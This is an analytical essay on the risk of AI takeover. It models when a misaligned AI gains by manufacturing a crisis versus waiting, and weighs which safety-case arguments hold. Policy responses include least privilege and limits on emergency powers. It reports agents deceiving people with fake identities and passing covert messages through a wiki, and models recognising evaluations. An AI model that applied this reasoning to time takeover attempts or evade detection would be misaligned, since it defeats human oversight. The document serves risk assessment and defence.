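Carlsmith's 2021 report estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 in six steps. He judges each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, so he does not, at least formally, treat the steps as independent.

| Step | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, advanced AI that makes plans and understands power | 65% |
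| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities gives a risk of about 5 percent, and he raised his estimate to over 10 percent in 2022. Using his low and high inputs instead gives results from about 1 to 40 percent.

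Openings are part of what a reader has to imagine when judging the fourth and fifth steps, so they are not a separate step. Suppose someone agreed with Carlsmith's 40 percent for the fifth step while thinking only of AIs that wait for a war, then raised it to 60 percent after considering AIs that could start one. The total would rise from about 5 percent to about 8 percent without any change to the method.

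Conditioning each step on the earlier ones is difficult in practice. Carlsmith warns that people may struggle to imagine having learned that the earlier steps were true, and so treat the steps as less correlated than they are. Yudkowsky gives an example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave each a 50 percent chance, for about 2 percent overall. When Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 74 percent. Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably judged the later stages without updating his view of Trump to assume he had passed the earlier ones.

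Yudkowsky also complains that people forget there may be several routes to the same result, and that they avoid assigning very high probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. He advises against the method altogether. Readers replied that the name makes a valid calculation sound like a fallacy, and one recalled that the best forecasters in a large forecasting project had used the method all the time. One surprising nomination can't settle whether the method is biased. But the difficulty he describes is real, and it applies here because someone who has just assumed that an AI is brilliant at persuasion and strategy may still judge the chance of a useful crisis as if the AI had no influence over it.

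Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks that Carlsmith's 5 percent is much too low, as he explains in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, also uses conditional steps, but its steps are four ways humanity might survive. Technical barriers might prevent AI from ever becoming extremely powerful, or people might prevent it by banning the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity (alignment), or people might reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would lead them to do so (oversight). Cappelen and colleagues judge each of these assuming that the earlier ones have failed.

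Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts their formula but shows how easy it is to put the wrong numbers into it. If each layer has a 50 percent chance of failing, the risk of destruction is 6.25 percent. But people would probably use AI to oversee AI, which won't work if the AI isn't aligned. Grossi treats oversight with and without AI as equally likely routes to success, and so halves the chance that oversight works once alignment has failed, which raises the risk to about 9.4 percent. A similar argument about bans on research raises it to 10.4 percent. Anyone who already allowed for failed alignment when choosing 50 percent doesn't need this correction.

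A manufactured crisis could also defeat several protections at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers ten safety techniques, each with a 10 percent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion. But if a severe crisis would disable all ten, and that crisis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the risk is about 1 in 1,000, which is ten million times higher. If the AI could cause the crisis itself, that estimate might be too low.

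Multiplying probabilities is not in itself a problem. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) multiply the probability of a catastrophe by the probability that it leads to a permanent loss such as extinction, and note that this step "requires no independence assumption". They then add the probability of reaching such an outcome without a catastrophe.

But they reject a single formula that multiplies capability, autonomy, access and other factors for every kind of risk, because a zero for any factor would make the whole risk zero. An AI with no direct access to the outside world might still affect it through people who act on its advice. Multiplying capability, affordances and naturally occurring opportunity has the same flaw, since the estimated risk in a calm world would be zero even if the AI could start a crisis.

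Some formulas that look like products are only checklists. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) writes risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, but explains that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". (Exposure there means contact with a hazard, not the discovery of a plot.)

### A race between events

The second calculation is about where the chance of an opening comes from. It considers an AI that would probably fail on an ordinary day and so needs an opening. The AI may get one by luck or make one, but people may expose an attempt, or replace or retrain the AI, before any opening comes. The result depends on which of these happens first.

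| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *L* | Usable natural openings per year | 0.05, or one every 20 years |
| *d* | Rate at which the AI's chance lapses, because people replace or retrain it | 0.2, or once every 5 years |
| *a* | Attempts per year to make an opening | 1 |
| *s* | Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% if clumsy, 30% if skilled |
| *e* | Chance that people expose an attempt and end the AI's prospects | 50% if clumsy, 20% if skilled |

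All other attempts fail without consequences, and the AI can try again.

Let *P* be the chance that the AI ever gets an opening. During a very short time *h*, an opening arrives with probability (*L* + *as*)*h*, and exposure or a lapse ends the AI's prospects with probability (*ae* + *d*)*h*. Otherwise nothing has changed, and the AI's chance is still *P*. Therefore

P = (L + as)h + [1 − (L + as + ae + d)h] × P.

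Solving for *P* makes *h* cancel out:

P = (L + as) / (L + as + ae + d).

An AI that never tries to make an opening has *a* = 0, so its chance is *L* / (*L* + *d*), or 20 percent in the example. Trying helps only if the full formula gives more than this. Multiplying out the two fractions and cancelling the terms they share leaves a simple condition:

s / e > L / d.

The left side is the number of successes per exposure, and the right side is the number of natural openings per lapse. In the example, waiting brings one opening for every four lapses, so the AI gains from trying only if it succeeds at least once for every four times people expose it.

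The clumsy AI succeeds once for every ten exposures, and trying to create an opening reduces its chance of getting one from 20 to 12.5 percent. The skilled AI succeeds three times for every two exposures, and trying raises its chance to about 47 percent.

More attempts increase the effect of trying but don't change whether it helps or hurts the AI's chance of success. At ten attempts a year, the clumsy AI's chance falls to about 10 percent and the skilled AI's rises to about 58 percent. As attempts increase further, natural openings and lapses stop mattering, and the AI's chance of success approaches *s* / (*s* + *e*), the same limit as for an AI that can only keep trying until it succeeds or people catch it.

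The condition also depends on the AI's prospects if it waits. If the world becomes calmer and a natural opening comes only once in 100 years, the chance of an opening for an AI that waits falls from 20 to about 5 percent, but the skilled AI's chance falls only from 47 to 44 percent. Even the clumsy AI would now do better by trying, with a chance of about 8 percent. Replacing AIs every year instead of every five years has a similar effect on the incentive to try. All three AIs become less likely to get an opening, but the clumsy AI again does slightly better by trying, because its chance from waiting is so small.

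### How far can we trust the formula?

The formula gives the long-run probability of an opening. An AI that may soon lose its chance, or that cares only about the next year, might choose differently.

| What the AI does | Opening within 1 year | Within 5 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 4% | 14% | 20% |
| Makes clumsy attempts | 7% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Makes skilled attempts | 25% | 46% | 47% |

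For about the first three and a half years, the clumsy AI is more likely to have had an opening than the AI that waits. The ability to make openings can therefore raise near-term risk even from an AI that would have done better to wait.

The formula works even if the rates change, as long as they keep the same proportions. If all of them doubled in a turbulent year, everything would happen sooner but the final chances would be the same. A change in the AI's skill matters more. Suppose the AI is clumsy for three years and skilled afterwards. If it makes attempts from the start, it has about a 16 percent chance of ever getting an opening, because people will probably catch it before it becomes skilled. If it waits until it is skilled, its chance is about 33 percent.

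The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but several may fail for the same reason. If they all depend on whether one particular government is easy to provoke, ten attempts are no more likely to succeed than one.

Failures may also make people more suspicious, even if nobody traces them to the AI. Suppose the skilled AI's first failure leaves all its later attempts with only the clumsy AI's odds. Its overall chance falls from 47 to 33 percent if it keeps trying, or to 36 percent if it gives up after that failure and waits. Both are still well above 20 percent, because most of the benefit came from the first attempt.

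Exposing one AI could make things harder for others as well. Carlsmith expects that serious failures could lead to product recalls, new laws, international agreements and perhaps bans on some automated systems. He thinks this might avert catastrophe, though that is less likely if AI improves very quickly. Grossi describes how a strong reaction could backfire. After a frightening incident, people might cut funding for AI research, but a powerful AI could still appear, mainly by improving itself, and their methods for controlling it would be out of date. In that case, exposing one AI would end its prospects but improve those of a later one. Grossi suggests something like this happened with nuclear power, where accidents led people to cut back research and left them with older, less safe reactors.

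Replacing an AI may not end the danger either. The formula counts a lapse as the end of the race, but if the replacement is also misaligned, a new race begins. If five such AIs followed one another, each with a 20 percent chance of an opening, the chance that at least one would get an opening is about 67 percent.

The most doubtful assumption may be that the AI knows its own odds. A clumsy AI that judged them correctly, and had time to wait, would not try to make an opening. It would keep its 20 percent chance, so having the option would not reduce the risk. The risk falls to 12.5 percent only if the AI tries when waiting would give it better odds. To think trying was worthwhile, it would have to believe that it succeeded more than 12.5 percent of the time, when the true figure is 5 percent, or badly underestimate how often people would catch it.

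That mistake is large but plausible, because an AI that compares a hundred plans and picks the most promising will tend to pick one whose chances it has overestimated. The opposite mistake is also possible. A skilled AI that underrated itself would keep waiting and miss most of its openings.

Nobody knows the real values of *s* and *e*. They can't be calculated from the human record, which omits unknown numbers of successes and failures, and there is no record of AI systems manufacturing crises. The condition is still useful because it depends only on two ratios. Someone who thinks exposure is much more likely than success, and that natural openings are common, can conclude that manufacturing a crisis is a poor strategy for an AI without estimating any of the four numbers precisely.

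### From an opening to a takeover

The risk of a takeover is the chance of an opening multiplied by the chance that the AI succeeds once it has one, and the problem with averages applies here too.

Suppose that an AI is equally likely to be clumsy or skilled, and that the clumsy one would succeed 10 percent of the time if it had an opening and the skilled one 60 percent. If both can only wait, each has a 20 percent chance of an opening, and the overall takeover risk is 7 percent. If both try to make openings, the risk is about 15 percent. Multiplying the average chance of an opening in that case, about 30 percent, by the average chance of success, 35 percent, gives only about 10 percent, because this method assumes that skill at making openings is unrelated to skill at using them.

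The increase comes from the skilled AI, whose share of the overall risk rises from 6 to 14 percentage points. The clumsy AI's share falls from 1 point to 0.6. Its failed attempts reduce the risk only slightly in this example because it would probably have wasted its opening anyway.

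## Which safety arguments still hold if openings can be made?

Some arguments that an AI is safe to use hold up well even if the AI can manufacture a crisis, while others fail, depending on their premises. Developers increasingly set out such arguments in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

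Arguments that an AI is safe come in four kinds, which match what the neighbours could say to reassure the family about the burglar. They could say that she can't pick locks, that she has no key, that someone is always at home, or that she is honest.

| Argument | What it rests on | What happens if an AI can make openings |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the skill | Capability | Holds while capability is low, then expires |
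| It lacks the means | Affordances | Holds in part, unless the AI can get more |
| Times are calm | Opportunity | Fails as capability grows |
| It has no wish to | The AI's aims | Holds, if people can establish that it is true |

### "It lacks the skill"

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a strict safety argument, that a system can't cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". This argument covers manufactured crises, because a system that can't cause serious harm can't start a war. The weaker claim that an AI couldn't take over on an ordinary day doesn't cover them, because the AI might be able to start a crisis in which it could take over.

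In mid-2026, the main reason for confidence was still that models lacked skill. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment in high-stakes settings as low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The reviewers, from METR, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review, but it removed nothing and they kept all their conclusions.

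*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged a similar risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models of summer 2025. Anthropic's rating was still very low in February 2026 but rose to low in August, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026).

It is also getting harder to show that a model lacks a skill. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on what the model could do. It still thought the model was probably unable to fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),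 catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. The argument that a model lacks a skill could therefore stop being true some time before anyone can prove that the model has the skill.

Most of this testing covers software and research, which are not the main skills needed to manufacture a crisis. An AI might be poor at running a month-long research project but good at provoking a government. AI was already beating expert persuaders in experiments by mid-2026, so a developer who argues that a model lacks the necessary skills should specify which ones.

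### "It lacks the means"

An AI needs tools both to start a crisis and to exploit one, so limits on its affordances make both harder. Suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of creating an opening and a 60 percent chance of succeeding if it gets one, for a total risk of 18 percent. A limit that halves only its chance of success reduces the risk to 9 percent. If the limit also reduces its chance of creating an opening to 10 percent, the risk falls to 3 percent.

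*A Structured Approach* lists what must be true for restrictions to keep an AI system from causing serious harm that it could otherwise cause. The restrictions must work, and people must not modify the system to get around them or steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). If an AI can manufacture a crisis, it must also be true that nobody loosens the restrictions during an emergency. The AI may create the crisis solely to get them loosened, as Sable does in Yudkowsky and Soares's story.

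People also loosen restrictions when there is no crisis. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* predicts that companies will give more capable AIs greater affordances and less supervision because this makes them more productive. A restriction can also be missing without anyone noticing. Constantin reports that for eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms it used to collect human feedback, which about 50,000 people could access. The danger there was human misuse, but any safety case that relies on a restriction fails if that restriction is off.

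*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicts that arguments from lack of skill and arguments from control will eventually fail, because both require an AI's capabilities to stay below some threshold. To show that an AI can't manipulate its way past the controls, developers have human testers try the best strategies they can think of. These tests become less convincing once the AI is as good at manipulation as the testers. Keeping the AI disconnected from the network should work for longer than a rule that depends on employees refusing persuasive requests, though the AI could talk someone into connecting the cable.

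### "Times are calm"

Developers seldom make this argument openly. Anthropic's report rests on eight main claims about capabilities, misalignment, safeguards and the company's analysis of threats, and none of them, as worded, concerns the state of the wider world. People are more likely to make the assumption without noticing, by picturing an ordinary year when they estimate the chance of a takeover.

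The possibility that an AI could create its own opening does little damage to safety arguments about a weak AI. But if an AI needs a crisis and can cause one, a year without a crisis shows only that it has not tried or has not yet succeeded.

Calm still has some value because it makes natural openings rarer and gives leaders more time to investigate a strange incident. But the lack of a crisis today doesn't mean an AI will have no opening tomorrow. A safety case that relies on calm could allow for this by setting an expiry date and a limit on capability. For example, it might apply for six months, and only to models that do badly on tests of persuasion and strategy.

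### "It has no wish to"

*Manipulation Attacks* concludes that safety cases for sufficiently advanced AI will have to show that the AI is trustworthy, meaning it could carry out an attack but reliably won't. The argument from trustworthiness still holds if the AI can make openings, because an AI that doesn't want power has no reason to make one.

This claim is hard to establish. Jurkovic and colleagues did not think Anthropic had come close to ruling out misalignment with confidence. The claim also applies only under the conditions that the safety case specifies, and a crisis can change those conditions. An AI that has behaved well in ordinary conditions may never have faced a war or a real chance of taking power. Developers can simulate such situations, but the AI may recognise the test. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its own assessment, noting that its models may be aware of evaluations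 more often than it believes.

### Three ways to estimate opportunity

Anyone estimating the risk has to decide how to treat opportunity. They can take it as an outside input, such as the historical rate of wars, or count it as part of capability and ask only what the AI could achieve. They can also treat it as a separate quantity and estimate it again for each level of capability. The figures below are invented yearly probabilities.

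| | Weak AI | Middling AI | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opening comes by luck | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| The AI makes one | 0.1% | 5% | 30% |
| Either happens | 5.1% | about 10% | about 34% |

Treating opportunity as an outside input means using 5 percent for all three. Other people can check this figure against the record of wars and disasters without guessing how an AI would start one. For the weak AI, the figure is almost exactly right, and a more elaborate model would add only a tenth of a percentage point, based on guesswork. But for the strong AI, the simple method misses more than four-fifths of the chance of an opening.

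Including opportunity in capability makes most sense for a superintelligence that could find or make an opening almost whenever it wanted. An evaluator would ask what the AI could bring about within a year, starting from an ordinary day. This makes manufactured crises hard to overlook, and the evaluator doesn't have to separate openings the AI found from those it made. But the method obscures how much the danger depends on outside events and on how closely people are guarding the AI. If a war began tomorrow, the AI might be much more dangerous with the same skills it has today.

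Redwood Research's essay gives an example of separate estimates, although they cover overall risk and not opportunity alone. Its author guesses that AIs able to triple the speed of AI research would pose a risk about as bad as a 0.25 percent chance of AI takeover, if developers made no specific effort to deal with hidden misalignment. The figure is 5 percent for AIs that increase the speed tenfold, and 25 percent for AIs just capable enough to automate the research fully. A single average of about 10 percent would be 40 times too high for the least capable AIs and less than half the figure for the most capable. METR similarly limited its pilot assessment of rogue deployments to the agents in use inside four companies during one month of 2026.

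All these numbers are hard to estimate. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. Making three guesses instead of one is therefore not necessarily an improvement. Even so, separate estimates seem best for AIs in the middle range, where a manufactured crisis could decide whether an attempt succeeds, because the estimator has to state when an AI becomes able to cause one. Treating crises as an outside input is good enough for weaker systems, as long as someone keeps checking that they are still weak.

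### Giving AI less access

At the start of a crisis, people may not know whether an AI caused it, so precautions are most useful if they work either way. One example is least privilege, an old rule in computer security that gives each person or program only the access its task requires. An AI that can't reach the electricity grid can't use it to start a crisis or to exploit one. Stix and colleagues recommend applying least privilege to an AI's permissions, and thinking through every action a new tool would make possible before giving it to the AI. They also recommend that people review where they use AI, particularly in the armed forces, critical infrastructure and AI research, and avoid some uses altogether.

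Restricting an AI's permissions makes it less useful, both in everyday use and in real emergencies. An AI without access to hospital records can't help trace an epidemic until someone changes its permissions. Stix and colleagues accept that reducing human oversight can have benefits, and want people to weigh these against the risks.

### Emergency plans

Somani, Friedman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response (*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, 2025). They recommend that developers decide in advance how to escalate a warning, rehearse the procedure, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) likewise urged the US government to learn from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where experts prepare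 for threats without knowing exactly what will happen or when. In September 2025, China issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI services, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

A manufactured crisis might not trigger a plan of this kind, because the plan starts only when someone recognises that an AI is out of control. If officials blamed a foreign state, they would turn to their plan for foreign attacks instead. A trigger based on what is happening would be safer than one based on its apparent cause. For instance, any national emergency could automatically start a review of which AI systems had received new powers.

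Exercises could test whether officials would notice that an AI had caused a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated crisis that RAND ran four times, with participants acting as the senior committee of the US National Security Council. A similar exercise could give two groups the same crisis, caused by an AI in one version and by something else in the other, without telling either group the cause. If both groups gave AI the same new powers, the response plan would need more work.

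Even a good response plan can fail if it is used too late. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, he recommends building resilience beforehand to limit what an AI could attack. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may not work if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. A crisis that distracted people for a few weeks might give an AI enough time to gain that control.

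### Rules for emergency powers

Governments could decide in advance which powers an AI may receive in an emergency, who has to approve them, and when they end. South Africa's constitution limits human governments in a similar way. A state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority of members, and any later one needs 60 percent. These rules apply whether the emergency is real or staged.

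An expiry date on an AI's powers may not be enough, because the AI could use three weeks of access to obtain accounts, equipment or contracts that it would keep afterwards. The rules would also need to cover those gains. The people approving the powers would need advice from a source other than that AI.

The main drawback is a slower and less flexible response. In a real pandemic, a rule might forbid the use of AI that would save the most lives, because nobody foresaw it. Governments could reduce this problem by testing likely emergency uses in advance, so that officials could approve them within hours. A determined leader may also ignore the rules, as President Yoon did in 2024, so it helps if parliament can vote to end the emergency.

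### Finding out who did it

Independent investigators can help whether the culprit is an AI, a government or nobody. In March 2010, the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank near the sea border with North Korea, and 46 sailors died. South Korea set up an investigation that included foreign experts and waited eight weeks for its findings before cutting off most trade with the North. The investigation concluded that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship. North Korea denied responsibility, so even a careful investigation did not settle the matter for everyone.

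AI makes this kind of investigation harder. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an old German-language wiki as a message board and made some edits under a name that looked like an administrator's. In another incident, agents in security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute created fake human identities and used them to deceive people. Investigators therefore can't assume that a message under a human name came from a human.

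People can die while an emergency is being investigated, so waiting for the findings may not always be worthwhile. Suppose that delaying new AI powers causes 10 units of harm in every emergency. In a manufactured emergency, granting them at once would cause 500 units, and investigators would discover the truth in time in half of cases. If 1 emergency in 20 is manufactured, waiting prevents an average of 12.5 units of harm per emergency and causes 10. If only 1 in 50 is manufactured, it prevents 5 and causes 10. Waiting therefore reduces total harm only if more than 1 emergency in 25 is manufactured.

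Nobody knows the real share, and it would probably rise as AI became better at making crises. But officials don't have to treat every power alike. They could immediately allow uses that are easy to reverse, such as having an AI summarise damage reports, and wait for the investigators' findings before connecting it to weapons or power stations.

### Testing persuasion and behaviour in crises

Tests of persuasion and crisis behaviour can help people judge when the argument from lack of skill no longer holds. A persuasion test measures one skill an AI would need to manufacture a crisis. A crisis simulation that began in peacetime could also show whether a model was willing to fabricate an incident.

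A bad test result is more informative than a good one. Somani and colleagues note that models may behave differently in tests than in use, so a model that creates no crisis in a simulation may still create one in the real world. Testing also takes money and delays releases, and a developer might restrict a useful model because of behaviour that the rules of the game encouraged, as the rules did in Payne's simulated nuclear crises.

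### Making crises less useful

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life and argues for making resilience a core part of national AI strategy. If a hospital can run on paper for a week, a network failure gives its managers less reason to hand emergency control to an AI. This holds whether the failure came from an AI, a foreign government or a faulty update.

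Getting any of these measures adopted may be difficult. In early 2025, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) asked 24 US-based experts to judge 11 kinds of legal and policy measures for *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, and found limited optimism about their feasibility. The experts answered more than a year before the break-in at Hugging Face, and that break-in may have made some measures easier to pass. Resilience has a further disadvantage in a budget dispute because the hospital has to pay for spare staff and regular practice with paper records every year, even in years when the network works.
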